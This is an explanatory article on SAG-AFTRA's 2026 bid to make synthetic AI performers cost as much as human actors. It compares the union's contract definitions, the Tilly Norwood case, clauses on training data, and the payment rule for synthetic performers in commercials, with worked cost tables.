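# SAG-AFTRA's attempt to make AI performers cost as much as human actors

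## What the union asked for in January 2026, and who was bargaining

SAG-AFTRA is the labour union that represents US film and television actors, as well as many other performers and broadcasters. In January 2026 it was about to negotiate a new contract with the Hollywood studios. One of the subjects was the synthetic performer, a character made with generative AI that looks like a real human but isn't recognisable as any particular person. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, said that month that he wanted such a character to cost a producer as much as a human actor would, an aim that can be called cost parity. If the cost were equal, he predicted, producers would "choose a human every time".

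He spoke on 8 January at CES, the consumer technology trade show in Las Vegas. The CES listing, *AI, Creativity, and Control*, describes a forty-minute session that the union presented and Matt Belloni of the media company Puck moderated. SAG-AFTRA (2026) released the conversation as a podcast two weeks later.

The Hollywood Reporter covered the remarks on cost. The A.V. Club, relaying that report, explained that the contract would require payments large enough to cancel out what a producer saves by using AI. The union had two precedents, a payment rule in its 2025 contract for advertisements and a record-label agreement that requires royalties even when a song uses a synthetic voice. For film and television, Crabtree-Ireland was describing a line of thinking a month before the talks opened. In the week they began, Davies wrote in *2 years after striking, SAG-AFTRA is reentering negotiations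 for a new contract* only that the union might propose a "Tilly tax". The press used this name, taken from an AI character called Tilly Norwood, for a fee that studios would pay the union when they used a synthetic performer. Crabtree-Ireland described the aim more generally in late March, at a Washington summit of the AFL-CIO, the main US federation of unions. Fortune (2026) reported his view that economic incentives should favour work for humans, and that collective bargaining had been the "fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI.

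The prediction about producers is an opinion about what they prefer when cost is not a factor. Crabtree-Ireland offered some grounds for it on stage. According to the notes in The Advertising Club's *CES 2026* (2026), he said that directors would rather work with actors than with algorithms, that AI's near-term value lay in efficiency, and that productions made wholly by AI were further off. If efficiency is the attraction, a charge that cancels the saving removes most of the reason to use a synthetic performer. It would do less to deter a producer who wanted one for another reason.

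"I am certainly not going to rule out a strike," Crabtree-Ireland said, according to Bleeding Cool's *SAG-AFTRA Hopeful About AMPTP Talks But "Strike Is a Possibility"*. "A strike is a possibility." He added that there was ample time to reach a deal, with talks starting on 9 February, but said the union would refuse "a deal that is not fair to our members". He was speaking about the contract talks as a whole, and did not say that the union would strike over synthetic performers alone. Deadline's report from the show, whose headline and opening lines appear in Ground News' *SAG-AFTRA Chief Won’t “Rule Out A Strike” Heading Into Contract Talks*, ties the remark to the coming negotiations with studios and streaming services. Davies expected the talks to focus on AI, streaming residuals, and the health and pension plans. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA, AMPTP Look for New Labor Contract In a Radically Changed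 Hollywood* named AI protections and streaming pay as the most prominent areas in which Crabtree-Ireland wanted significant improvement.

### The two sides and their contracts

SAG-AFTRA was formed in 2012 by the merger of two unions founded in the 1930s, according to America's Work Force Union Podcast's *Duncan Crabtree-Ireland on How SAG and AFTRA Finally Became One Union*. One was the Screen Actors Guild, and the other had begun among radio performers. SAG-AFTRA says it has about 160,000 members, including actors, dancers, puppeteers, stunt performers, singers, voiceover artists, disc jockeys and broadcast journalists. Few of them are famous. Sean Astin, best known for the *Lord of the Rings* films, was elected the union's president in September 2025 with 79% of the vote. In January 2026 he attended CES with about 20 of the union's staff and told TechRadar (2026) that he was worried about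 background actors, who fill out crowds and street scenes.

Crabtree-Ireland was both national executive director, the union's senior staff post, and chief negotiator, and had led the 2023 negotiations and strike. In October 2026 the union promoted him to chief executive with a contract that runs through 2032, according to Fuster (2026), in *Duncan Crabtree-Ireland Promoted to SAG-AFTRA CEO With 4-Year Contract Extension*.

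The union was bargaining with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which negotiates jointly for the studios, television networks and streaming services. Its president, Greg Hessinger, had taken over from Carol Lombardini in spring 2025. He had once been executive director of the Screen Actors Guild.

A union contract binds only the companies that sign it, known as signatory producers. SAG-AFTRA negotiates a separate contract for each field because its members work in industries whose employers have little in common. Advertising agencies, for example, do not belong to the AMPTP, and record labels earn money from performances differently from film studios. The TV/Theatrical Contracts cover films, scripted prime-time drama and streaming content, according to AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026). The Commercials Contract covers advertisements,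 and the union negotiates it with the Joint Policy Committee (JPC), which represents advertisers and their agencies. SAG-AFTRA also lists agreements for video games, music, network television and the Spanish-language broadcaster Telemundo.

These contracts expire at different times, and TheWrap reported that terms in one often influence the next. When the union bargained with the studios in 2026, it could cite a rule that advertisers had accepted in 2025, though that rule did not bind the studios.

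### How an actor is paid

A producer who hires an actor under a union contract makes several kinds of payment, so "as much as a human" could mean any of them or the total. The table's film rate comes from the Association of Talent Agents' *SAG-AFTRA Theatrical Wage Table*. Its advertising rates come from SAG-AFTRA's (2025) rate sheet for the year to 31 March 2026, which was in effect when Crabtree-Ireland spoke.

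| Payment | What it is for | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | The minimum for a kind of work | $1,283 a day for a film performer, from 1 July 2026 | Association of Talent Agents |
| Session fee | Making a commercial | $822.30 for a principal performer | SAG-AFTRA |
| Use and holding fees | Showing a commercial, or keeping the right to show it | $3,675 for 52 weeks of use | SAG-AFTRA |
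| Residuals | Further showings of a film or programme | A streaming bonus when 20% of a service's subscribers watch a title; 75% goes to its performers | TheWrap |
| Benefit contributions | The union's health and pension plans | 23.5% of pay, for commercials | SAG-AFTRA |

Scale is the union minimum, and well-known actors negotiate far above it. In 2025, RTÉ asked why a studio would keep paying stars if an AI character could do the work, and used $20 million as its figure for Timothée Chalamet. The minimum also depends on the size of the production. SAGindie's *SAG-AFTRA TV/Theatrical Contract Updates (2026)* (2026) gives the daily minimum on an ultra-low-budget film as $257 from July 2026, about a fifth of the standard rate. A fee equal to scale would be a serious cost for a producer casting a minor role, but a trivial one for a studio that would otherwise have hired a star.

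In advertising, the session fee is often the smaller part of the bill. A 52-week use fee of $3,675 is about four and a half times the principal's session fee, and benefit contributions on the session alone add $193. A charge for synthetic performers that matched only the session fee would leave out most of what a human principal earns from a long-running commercial. Extras earn less than principals. XR Extreme Reach's *SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Session and Use Summary* (2026) lists a main rate of $466.60 for a general extra and $711.80 for a hand model for the year from April 2026.

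Residuals are harder to match in advance, because nobody knows during filming how often people will watch a film. For decades, residuals from repeat showings on broadcast and cable television kept many actors solvent between jobs. Streaming has eroded that income, and TheWrap notes that the newer bonus doesn't directly replace it, because it pays out only for titles that reach the viewing threshold. Three quarters of the bonus goes to the title's own cast and the rest to a fund for film and television performers generally, so both sides were already familiar with payments to actors who had no part in a production.

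Benefit contributions matter for a similar reason. They are based on performers' pay, and a synthetic performer isn't paid. Every role that moves from a human to a synthetic performer reduces contributions to the health and pension plans, unless the contract requires the producer to contribute anyway. The actor also loses earnings that count towards the yearly minimum members must reach to qualify for health cover.

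Work was already scarce when the talks began. TheWrap, citing the permit office FilmLA, reported that shoot days in Los Angeles County in 2025 were 46.5% below their 2022 level. The decline had causes other than AI, including the end of a boom in television production, but it left many members with little to fall back on.

### What the 2023 strike left open

SAG-AFTRA's previous contract with the studios came out of a 118-day strike in 2023, which overlapped with a 148-day writers' strike. In a message to members during the dispute, SAG-AFTRA said that 98% had authorised the strike and that streaming and AI had made a new kind of contract necessary. TheWrap, however, reported that the studios would not budge on streaming pay, and that this was the main reason the dispute lasted so long.

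On AI, the 2023 bargaining dealt mostly with digital replicas, which are computer-made versions of identifiable performers that can give performances the performers never gave. According to Axios' *Actors get AI compensation in historic contract* (2023), a performer who took part in making a replica was generally entitled to pay for its creation and use, and to residuals where the use would normally generate them. If a producer built the replica from existing material instead, the performer bargained freely over the price.

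Such rules need a person who can consent and be paid, and a synthetic performer offers no such person. Developers train the model on the work of many actors, and the resulting character doesn't resemble any of them closely enough for anyone to claim it. Axios noted in November 2023 that consent and compensation for synthetic performers were already causing conflict among the union's members. Some members thought the AI terms were too weak in general. The leadership replied, "We achieved the best possible deal," which the Los Angeles Times quoted in the headline of *SAG-AFTRA leaders defend AI protections* (2023).

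In a conversation at the South by Southwest festival in March 2024, which SAG-AFTRA published, Crabtree-Ireland said that the 2023 talks had focused more on replicas of real actors than on fully synthetic ones. By January 2026, according to The A.V. Club, he had acknowledged that the contract contained less protection against AI than he would have liked.

### Tilly Norwood

The question stayed fairly abstract until the second half of 2025, when a publicity campaign promoted a synthetic performer named Tilly Norwood. Eline Van der Velden, a Dutch actor turned producer who founded the AI production studio Particle6, created Norwood as an experiment, according to USC's *AI Actors Enter Hollywood* (2025). Sobhanian's *Tilly Norwood* dates the character's first appearance to a short teaser video in July 2025. Norwood also appears in *AI Commissioner*, an AI-generated short film scripted by ChatGPT.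 The University of Melbourne's *Would you watch a film with an AI actor?* explains that no actor performs Norwood, whereas older computer-generated characters usually depend on a human actor's recorded movements or voice.

The wider reaction came that autumn, after Xicoia, a Particle6 venture that described itself as an AI talent studio, was announced at the Zurich Film Festival. Talk that agencies were interested in the character angered many actors. In a statement reproduced by Fortune (2025), the union said Norwood "is not an actor" but a computer-generated character whose makers had trained the program on performers' work "without permission or compensation". It accused them of "using stolen performances to put actors out of work" and said it opposed replacing human performers with synthetic ones.

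That statement complains about lost work and about the use of actors' past performances to train models. Cost parity would address only the lost work, by charging producers each time they use a synthetic performer. It would not directly help the actors whose performances trained the model unless some of the money reached them. Jonathan Handel, an entertainment lawyer, told TheWrap before the talks that he expected the union to raise payment for training separately. Studio insiders told TheWrap that the AMPTP would resist, arguing that training a model brings in no direct revenue.

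Norwood had done little acting. In October 2025 Michigan Public's *Could 'the next Scarlett Johansson or Natalie Portman' be an AI avatar?* (2025) found only social media clips in which the character delivered monologues to the camera, which left it unclear whether Norwood could play a scene with anyone else. By February 2026, Davies wrote, Norwood had yet to star in a major project, and some AI specialists told TheWrap that the technology could not yet produce a synthetic performer good enough for a Hollywood film. The union had reason to bargain before the technology reached that point. Film and television contracts normally last three years, and the AMPTP was expected to ask for five, so terms agreed in 2026 would still apply near the end of the decade, when the technology might be more capable.

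The contract the two sides reached in May 2026 sets no fixed fee for synthetic performers in film and television. Instead, a producer must show that the synthetic performer brings "significant additional value", a phrase quoted in Screen Global Production's *SAG-AFTRA reveals details of new four-year deal with producers* (2026). TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* describes the negotiation and arbitration system that backs this requirement.

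## What counts as an AI performer

A film or television producer has to show "significant additional value" only if the character on screen counts as a synthetic performer. SAG-AFTRA has agreed three definitions of that term with employers, and they differ enough that one character could be synthetic in an advertisement but not in a film. The oldest is in SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Memorandum of Agreement* (2023), which settled that year's strike. SAG-AFTRA (2025) adapted it for the Commercials Contract. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) summarises the third, from the 2026 contract, which now calls such a character a "Synthetic". Members ratified that contract with 91.4% in favour, according to Screen Daily.

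| Condition | 2023 TV/Theatrical | 2025 Commercials | 2026 TV/Theatrical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the clear impression of a human performer | Yes, intentionally | Yes, intentionally | Yes, intentionally |
| Not recognisable as an identifiable performer | Yes | Yes, by reference to what the producer "knows or should know" | Yes |
| No human voice | Yes ("natural person") | Yes ("human performer") | Yes ("natural person") |
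| No human hired for the role | Yes | No such condition | Yes |
| Not a digital replica | Yes | Yes | Not listed separately |
| Made with generative AI | In the rule, not the definition | In the rule's heading, not the definition | Yes |

The three agree on appearance. The producer must intend the character to pass for a human performer, and the character must actually pass for one. A stylised cartoon person doesn't meet this condition, nor does a failed attempt at realism that no viewer would take for an actor. What the character is supposed to be in the story doesn't matter here, though it matters elsewhere in the film and television rules.

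Recognisability separates synthetic performers from digital replicas, but the 2023 wording leaves a gap between them. If a producer generates what it believes is a new face, and the face happens to look like a working actor, the character isn't a synthetic performer, because viewers can recognise the actor. It isn't clearly a replica either, because the definition of a replica made without the actor's involvement covers only a likeness the producer intended. The Commercials Contract makes the producer's knowledge relevant, but has no express rule for a producer who checks carefully and still misses the resemblance.

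A character with a human voice falls outside all three definitions, no matter how the producer made its face. The film and television wording requires only a "natural person", who could be the director or a crew member, while the advertising wording is stricter and requires a "human performer".

### Digital replicas, visual effects and animation

The 2023 agreement recognises two kinds of digital replica. A producer creates an employment-based replica with the physical participation of an actor it employs on the film, for example by scanning them, and uses it in scenes the actor didn't perform. An independently created replica is a recognisable likeness of an actor the producer hasn't hired for the role. It must play a character, so a likeness of an actor appearing as themselves doesn't count.

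Producers can now build a replica of an actor from footage they shoot for the film, without scanning the actor. The Association of Talent Agents says the 2026 contract treats these "no scan" replicas as employment-based, with all the protections that follow. For independently created replicas, where pay was previously open to negotiation, the contract also sets a minimum at the day performer rate and adds residuals.

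The Commercials Contract has a single, broader definition. It defines a digital replica as a computer program that a producer makes wholly or partly from a performer's voice, image or performance, and that can generate new performances. The definition doesn't mention whether the performer is recognisable.

Ordinary visual effects fall outside the synthetic performer rules because of how they are made. The 2023 and 2025 contracts describe generative AI as AI that learns patterns from data and uses them to produce content. They exclude "traditional AI" programmed for specific functions, such as computer-generated imagery and visual effects. A lifelike digital human that effects artists model by hand is therefore not a synthetic performer. This boundary is likely to become harder to apply as effects software adds generative features. The Commercials Contract also lets producers use later versions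 of the digital tools they have historically used to replicate or alter performances, including tools with AI components.

A replica and a synthetic performer can look equally convincing on screen. Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap that there was "very little distinction" between them in capability, and that the main difference was the union performer behind the replica, who has rights to consent and pay. The producer generally has to describe the intended use reasonably specifically before the actor agrees to it. If the replica plays scenes the actor would otherwise have performed in person, the producer pays for the days those scenes would have taken, unless the actor's existing fee already covers them. Four such days at the July 2026 minimum of $1,283 a day would come to $5,132, before any residuals. For an advertisement, the actor receives one and a half session fees, one of which can count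 towards use fees, plus the same use and holding fees as for appearing in person.

Actors can also withhold the use of their replicas by going on strike. Under the Commercials Contract, a strike suspends any consent to create new performances with a replica. The 2026 film and television deal also restricts the use of replicas during strikes.

When a synthetic performer fills a role, there is no actor who can refuse it, hold out for a higher rate or go on strike. The union therefore bargains instead, and any payment has to go to a collective body. In advertising, for example, health and pension plans receive it.

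### Generated characters with a human voice or body

A generated face with a hired actor's voice is not a "synthetic performer" under any of the three contracts, because a human supplies the voice. This holds even if the face looks human, resembles no real person and comes from a generative model. The producer does not have to notify the union about the face. The voice actor works under the contract's ordinary terms, but the actor who might have appeared on screen loses the job. A producer could replace most of an on-screen cast this way.

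A generated face that follows an actor's recorded movements is harder to classify. If the actor also speaks the lines, the character does not meet the voice condition and is not synthetic. If AI produces the voice, the classification depends on the contract. In film and television, the character is still not synthetic, because the producer has hired a human for the role. The actor still works under the union contract, since SAG-AFTRA listed confirmed coverage of performance capture (the recording of an actor's movements and expressions) among its gains in 2023.

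The Commercials Contract has no condition about hiring, so an advertiser could pay an actor to perform the movements and still owe a further payment because the result counts as a synthetic performer. The advertiser could dispute this, because the contract's section on replicas lists motion capture processing among the established techniques that producers may continue to use. An arbitrator would have to decide whether putting a generated face over the recorded movements is still that technique.

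### Prompting with a real actor

A producer can also use a real actor to create a character whom nobody recognises. The 2023 agreement covers part of this practice. If a prompt includes an actor's name and a facial feature, and the resulting character has eyes, a nose, a mouth or ears that are recognisably that actor's, the producer must get the actor's consent and bargain with them over the use. Uses that the First Amendment protects, such as satire, parody and biographical drama, are exempt.

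The Commercials Contract goes further, requiring an advertiser to get consent if it creates a synthetic performer by prompting with a performer's name, or with any image, photograph or recording of the performer, even if the result doesn't resemble them. The advertiser must also pay at least the minimum session fee. That fee covers everything the advertiser owes under the AI section, so it replaces the ordinary payment for a synthetic performer. The ordinary payment can also include use and holding fees, so the minimum for a character based on a named actor may be lower than for other synthetic performers, though the actor can refuse or ask for more.

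The contracts differ on when a producer who uploads an actor's photograph needs the actor's consent. If viewers can recognise the actor in the finished character, the producer has probably made a replica and needs consent for that reason. If only the eyes are recognisable, the film and television rule requires consent if the prompt included both the actor's name and the feature, so a producer who uploaded the photograph without the name could argue that the rule doesn't apply. The advertising rule requires consent even if the producer used only the photograph.

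The same logic applies to a face blended from several actors. Under the 2023 text, a producer who gives a character one performer's eyes and another's mouth needs consent from each of them. If the producer keeps blending until no feature is recognisable, the film and television contracts treat the character as an ordinary synthetic performer and the actors have no individual claim. An advertiser who put the actors' photographs into the prompt would still need consent from every actor. The actors might also argue that the result is a replica of each of them, because the advertising definition is broad. However, the replica rules apply only where the use would make the person a principal or extra performer in the commercial.

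The advertising rule protects more people in theory, but it is harder to enforce. An actor who sees an unfamiliar face in a commercial can't tell whose photographs went into the prompt. The actor has no reason to complain unless the producer admits using their photographs or keeps records that come to light.

### Crowds, dragons and robots

The figures in a generated crowd may look human but resemble no real person and have no human voice. Whether the film and television rules apply to them depends on whom they replace. Under the 2023 agreement, a producer must notify the union when a synthetic performer replaces "a performer who would have been engaged" under the contract. The agreement usually refers to "performers" and "background actors" separately, so a producer could argue that extras aren't "performers" under this rule.

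It also covers background actors only up to a maximum number. Beyond that number, a generated figure at the back of a stadium doesn't replace anyone the union's terms would have covered. Producers may not use replicas of background actors to avoid hiring up to the maximum, but that prohibition doesn't mention synthetic figures. The replica rules also don't cover "tiling", which is duplicating footage of real extras to make a crowd look larger. The Commercials Contract is clearer because it expressly makes its AI sections part of the terms for extras, but a figure too small or blurred to give the clear impression of a performer would still fail the definition.

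A generated dragon doesn't look human, and the 2023 agreement expressly leaves producers free to generate non-human characters, as they have customarily done. The dragon's voice is a separate issue, because an actor might otherwise have recorded it. In a live-action film, a dragon is not a "human role", so an AI voice probably doesn't trigger the duty to notify the union. For animation, the parties removed the human-role criterion, and producers must notify the union and bargain whenever they use a synthetic voice instead of a voice actor, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Summary of the Tentative 2023 Television Animation Agreement*.

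A metal robot in generated video is treated the same way as the dragon. A robot that looks human is a harder case. It can meet the definition because it gives the impression of a human performer, but the film and television rules apply to a synthetic performer in a human role that a human would otherwise perform. A producer could argue that an android is not a human role. The union could reply that human actors have played androids for decades and that one of them would otherwise have had the part. Crabtree-Ireland seems to assume that the rules apply. He told TheWrap that a producer might justify using a synthetic performer by saying that the character is synthetic, and a producer needs a justification only if the contract covers the case.

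### Tilly Norwood

The android argument could apply to Norwood's first feature film, *Misaligned*. Particle6 announced in July 2026 that Norwood would play the lead (CP24, *Creator defends AI ‘actor’ Tilly Norwood after feature film backlash*, 2026). The character is an AI being with "no real body" and "no childhood" (Pierrepont, *AI actor Tilly Norwood set for debut amid controversy*, 2026). A signatory producer making such a film could claim that the lead is not a human role, even though the character looks like a young woman.

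Norwood plainly gives the impression of a human, and generative AI produced the face. In *Tilly is my Mickey Mouse*, Van der Velden told Priestley that her team used publicly available tools and needed almost 2,000 iterations to get the character right. She said she wanted an original character and didn't want to infringe anyone's likeness. Her statement is evidence of what she intended, but the definitions also depend on whether viewers recognise a real person in the character.

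Particle6 generated Norwood's song "Take the Lead" with Suno, an AI music program, and Futurism described the singing voice as highly processed and uncanny. This suggests that no human sang it. It is less clear how the company makes Norwood's speaking voice. If an actor supplies that voice, Norwood falls outside all three definitions.

Van der Velden now sometimes performs Norwood herself, a change since the University of Melbourne wrote that no actor performs the character. Priestley reports that Van der Velden either prompts the character, with unpredictable results, or acts the scene and has Norwood overlaid on her performance. She acted out the character's movements and expressions for the song's video, according to PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Tilly Norwood Drops Dreadful Music Video* (2026).

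If a signatory producer hired van der Velden to act the role in this way, Norwood would arguably not be a synthetic performer in that film. The definition depends on whether the producer has hired a human for the role, so prompting some of the scenes might make no difference. In an advertisement, Norwood would still be a synthetic performer under the same arrangement, because the Commercials Contract lacks the hiring condition.

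SAG-AFTRA has not drawn these distinctions in public. According to Pierrepont, it warned signatory producers that using synthetic performers requires them to give notice and bargain. Van der Velden prefers another category. "I see it more as animation," she said in FEED Magazine's *IBC keynote Eline van der Velden on creating AI actor Tilly Norwood*. That label wouldn't necessarily help a producer, because the union's animation agreement has the broader rule on synthetic voices.

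### The actors in the training data

The union's complaint about "stolen performances" is about the training data, so it applies whether or not the finished character resembles anyone. According to Pierrepont, Sean Astin has argued that credit and compensation must follow the work that an AI character draws on. On this view, a synthetic performer does have people behind it, but too many to identify.

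Van der Velden told Priestley that Norwood had not been trained on proprietary data. She also said that image tools learn the shape of a woman's face from "billions and billions" of pieces of data. Her answer covers how Particle6 used tools built by other companies, so it doesn't establish what data those companies trained their models on or whether the people in that data agreed to its use.

The advertising rule on prompting gives the objection some support. Advertisers have accepted that an actor can have a claim to a character made from the actor's photograph even when nobody can see the resemblance. Training also uses people's images, only earlier in the process, so it is fair to ask why those people should have no claim. The best answer is that a prompt singles out an individual, whereas no one can say how much any one actor in a large training set contributed to a particular face. That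 is a serious obstacle to paying actors individually, but less of one to a collective fund, which doesn't need to trace each contribution.

A charge on synthetic performers would be a crude way to compensate actors for the use of their performances in AI training. A producer might use a model trained on those performances to generate a leading role, a dragon or a replica of a consenting star, but would owe the charge only for the leading role. The contracts therefore cover training in separate clauses, which vary widely in strength.

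In 2023 the studios agreed only to meet the union regularly to discuss "appropriate remuneration, if any" for using film and television performances to train systems that create synthetic performers. Under the 2026 deal, according to the Association of Talent Agents, a producer must also notify the union in writing if an unaffiliated company pays the producer for the right to train a publicly available, commercial AI system on performances. The union can then ask for a meeting to discuss the licence, including any payment to performers, but it can't veto the licence. The notice requirement doesn't cover studios that train their own internal models or licences between affiliated companies.

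The Commercials Contract is much stricter. Advertisers and agencies may not train generative AI on performances given under the contract, or authorise anyone else to do so, without the union's consent. The ban applies even to performances recorded before 2025. But a producer can still transfer its rights in a commercial, and is then no longer responsible for whether the new owner complies.

These clauses do not bind an AI developer that has not signed a union contract. If such a developer copies films or advertisements without a licence from the producer, the actors in them have no claim against it under these agreements.

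## The payment rule already in force for advertisements

Advertisers had been working under a payment rule for synthetic performers since April 2025, nine months before Crabtree-Ireland talked about equal cost at CES. A synthetic performer in a commercial that streams for a year costs about a third as much as a human paid scale, according to the two sides that wrote the rule, in the Joint Policy Committee's *Joint Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) Regarding the 2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contracts* (2025). TheWrap instead described the charge as a royalty equal to what a union actor would have earned for the same job, which would mean the union had already won cost parity in commercials.

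### What the clauses require

Section XX.1 of the memorandum that SAG-AFTRA and the JPC signed in May 2025 opens by barring advertisers from choosing such a character "primarily or materially" to save money "in the engagement of performers". Because of the word "materially", an advertiser with a good creative reason would still break the rule if saving on actors' pay was also a significant part of the decision. But the ban covers only savings on performers, so an advertiser who generated a beach scene to avoid flying a crew to the coast could argue that the saving came from travel and crew.

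Motive is hard to prove from outside, and the section doesn't assign the burden of proof to either side or require the advertiser to record its reasons. The union would have to bring a claim to arbitration under the contract's general procedure. If it won, the advertiser would owe the benefit plans the "economic equivalent" of what a human would have earned in the role, including session, use and holding fees.

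An advertiser may generally use a synthetic performer only in a commercial that also has a human principal. If at least one human principal appears on camera, the advertiser must still pay 1.5 session fees, plus contributions to the pension and health plans, within 30 days of the first air date. The memorandum bases those contributions on the 1.5 session fees and on the scale use and holding fees that a human would have received.

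Under that last sentence, the advertiser works out what a human would have earned in use and holding fees, and pays the plans only the contribution percentage of that sum. The joint answers, which the Joint Policy Committee (JPC) last updated in August 2025, state that "The contribution amount is not the actual use and holding fees." The memorandum's wording is easy to misread as making the advertiser pay the fees themselves, and StreamTV Insider's *As AI ‘performers’ enter ads, XR helps track rights, payment compliance* presents it that way. The advertisers' lawyers, including the JPC's chief negotiator, Stacy Marcus, didn't clear this up at first, because they announced the deal in almost the same words as the memorandum (Marcus, Isselin and Faro, 2025, *2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contracts MOAs Transform in the Digital Age*). An arbitrator could in theory prefer the other reading, but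 would have to set aside what both parties have told the industry their words mean.

The joint answers compare this calculation with one the industry already used for stock footage, which is ready-made film that advertisers license from a library. According to XR's *Temporary Waiver Regarding the Use of Third-Party Stock Footage*, the union had argued that anyone in such footage who qualified as a principal in the finished commercial was due payment, while the JPC had argued that the contract didn't cover them. The precedent may help explain why the charge is modest. In both cases, a figure on screen fills a principal's role, though the advertiser has hired nobody to play it.

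Holding fees caused some confusion, since an advertiser pays them to keep an actor from working for competitors and a synthetic performer has no other work to turn down. The joint answers confirm that the advertiser owes no holding fees for a synthetic performer and only includes them in the total used to calculate its contribution. The commercial can run for up to 24 months, the same limit as with human performers. After that, an advertiser needs the consent of any human principals to keep using a commercial, and they can ask for more money. A synthetic performer gives the union no such leverage, unless the other people in the commercial withhold consent.

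Extras cost less because they don't earn use or holding fees. For a synthetic extra in a commercial with a human principal on camera, the advertiser pays 1.5 times an extra's session fee, plus contributions on that amount. Once it has paid 45 human extras for a crowd scene, it can add synthetic ones without charge, as it already could with older methods of filling out a crowd. If it later moves a synthetic extra it has paid for into a new commercial, it owes only one contribution, based on one session fee.

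### A year of streaming, in dollars

For the year to 31 March 2027, the rate sheet from XR, which handles payments to performers in commercials, lists a session fee of $855.20 for an on-camera principal and a fee of $10,000 for one year of streaming use. The session fee rose by 4% on 1 April 2026. Marcus (2026) reminded advertisers in *2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract & Audio Commercials Contract Rate Sheets* that the annual increases don't apply to streaming fees.

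In a guide to holding fees, SAG-AFTRA (2026) explains that the advertiser can credit the session fee against the first use fee, and that a one-year streaming purchase already includes the holding fees. A human actor paid at scale therefore receives $10,000 in total. An actor whose digital replica performs in a new commercial receives slightly more, because the advertiser owes 1.5 session fees and can credit only one of them.

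| | Human at scale | Digital replica | Synthetic performer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session fees | $855.20 | $1,282.80 | $1,282.80 |
| One-year streaming fee | $10,000.00 | $10,000.00 | None |
| Credit for one session fee | −$855.20 | −$855.20 | None |
| Separate holding fees | None | None | None |
| **Fees paid** | **$10,000.00** | **$10,427.60** | **$1,282.80** |
| Contributions on those fees (23.5%) | $2,350.00 | $2,450.49 | $301.46 |
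| Contributions on the streaming fee a human would have earned (23.5%) | Included above | Included above | $2,350.00 |
| **Total cost at 23.5%** | **$12,350.00** | **$12,878.09** | **$3,934.26** |
| **Total cost at 19.95%** | **$11,995.00** | **$12,507.91** | **$3,533.72** |

The lower contribution rate is for companies that have authorised the JPC to bargain for them. At either rate, the synthetic performer saves the advertiser roughly $8,400. The figures leave out the cost of generating the character, and the travel, wardrobe and shooting time that a human needs. They also assume the advertiser made the replica from footage it had already shot. A separate scanning day would add another session fee. It is unclear whether the advertiser may credit a session fee before working out the contribution on the synthetic performer's streaming fee, as it could with a human. If it may, the synthetic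 total falls by about another $200.

Under TheWrap's reading, an advertiser would owe the $10,000 itself, with contributions and without any credit, for a total of about $13,900. That is more than a human costs, so the rule would achieve cost parity. The parties have chosen the other reading of the sentence, under which the rule falls far short of parity.

The saving also depends on how long the commercial runs, because the 1.5 session fees stay the same while use fees grow. These totals use the streaming rates on the same sheet and the 23.5% contribution rate:

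| Streaming period | Use fee | Human at scale | Synthetic performer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | $1,300 | $1,605.50 | $1,889.76 |
| 13 weeks | $3,000 | $3,705.00 | $2,289.26 |
| 1 year | $10,000 | $12,350.00 | $3,934.26 |

For a four-week run, the synthetic performer costs the advertiser more than a human. The two cost the same when the use fee is about $1,584, and above that the human costs increasingly more. A commercial on the national broadcast networks can reach the cap of $20,000 in use fees within 13 weeks. A human would then cost $24,700 and a synthetic performer $6,284, about a quarter as much. The charge comes closest to the cost of a human, or exceeds it, in small campaigns where an actor would have earned little, and it falls furthest short in the large ones that can support an actor for much of a year.

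The rule is an even weaker deterrent to replacing actors who earn more than scale. The advertiser calculates the ordinary payment from scale fees, regardless of whom the character replaces. It pays $3,934 even if it would otherwise have hired someone for $50,000.

### Commercials with no human on camera

The fixed formula applies only when a human principal appears on camera. For a commercial that uses only synthetic performers, the memorandum requires the advertiser and the union to negotiate in good faith over "the amount of the contribution, if any". The words "if any" allow them to agree on no contribution. Marcus and colleagues kept those words when they described the deal to advertisers, but SAG-AFTRA (2025) left them out of its summary of the new provisions, which refers simply to bargaining over the amount payable.

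A commercial with no humans may therefore cost less than one with some, even though the rule's general principle is that synthetic performers should appear alongside humans. For the same year of streaming, a script with two on-camera principals costs $24,700 with two humans at scale and $16,284 with one human and one synthetic performer. If the union and the advertiser applied the ordinary charge to two synthetic performers, the total would be $7,869. The union would have to negotiate slightly more than twice the ordinary charge for each synthetic performer to make the all-synthetic version as expensive as the mixed one.

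The union has some leverage in these negotiations. The ban on economic motives also covers all-synthetic commercials, and an advertiser that has removed every actor will find it especially hard to argue that their pay had no material bearing on the decision. The Joint Policy Committee tells advertisers to contact it first and to be ready to explain why they aren't engaging any human principals. An unconvincing explanation could later become evidence in an arbitration. But the duty to bargain in good faith doesn't require the advertiser to agree. The clause sets no deadline or default amount, and it doesn't stop the advertiser from running the commercial while the talks continue.

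The memorandum's two cases also don't cover a commercial with synthetic performers on screen and a human narrator off camera. It isn't exclusively synthetic, but it has no human principal on camera. The joint answers treat it like an all-synthetic commercial, so the payment is negotiable rather than set by the fixed formula.

### What it costs to break the ban

An advertiser caught using a synthetic performer to save money owes what a human would have earned. In the one-year example that is $10,000, or about two and a half times the ordinary payment. This is less than the $12,350 a human would have cost the advertiser, because the clause refers to the performer's pay and doesn't mention employer contributions. The union could argue that the "economic equivalent" includes them, but even then the advertiser would only pay what it should have paid originally. An advertiser that thinks the union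 is unlikely to find out, or to prove its motive, has little to lose by trying.

The payment for breaking the ban is the equivalent of what a human would have earned. On short runs, this can be less than the ordinary charge for a synthetic performer. A human in a four-week streaming commercial would have earned $1,300, whereas the ordinary charge is $1,890. A human general extra would have earned a session fee of $466.60, whereas the ordinary charge for a synthetic extra is about $864. If the payment for breaking the ban replaces the ordinary charge, an advertiser in either position would pay less by admitting that it wanted to save money.

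The drafters can hardly have intended that, which is a good reason to think advertisers owe both payments. The one-year total would then be $13,934, slightly more than a human costs. The memorandum gives this reading some support, because the sentence introducing the ordinary payment has no exception for advertisers who have broken the ban. However, it doesn't expressly state that both payments are due, and the joint answers don't address the question.

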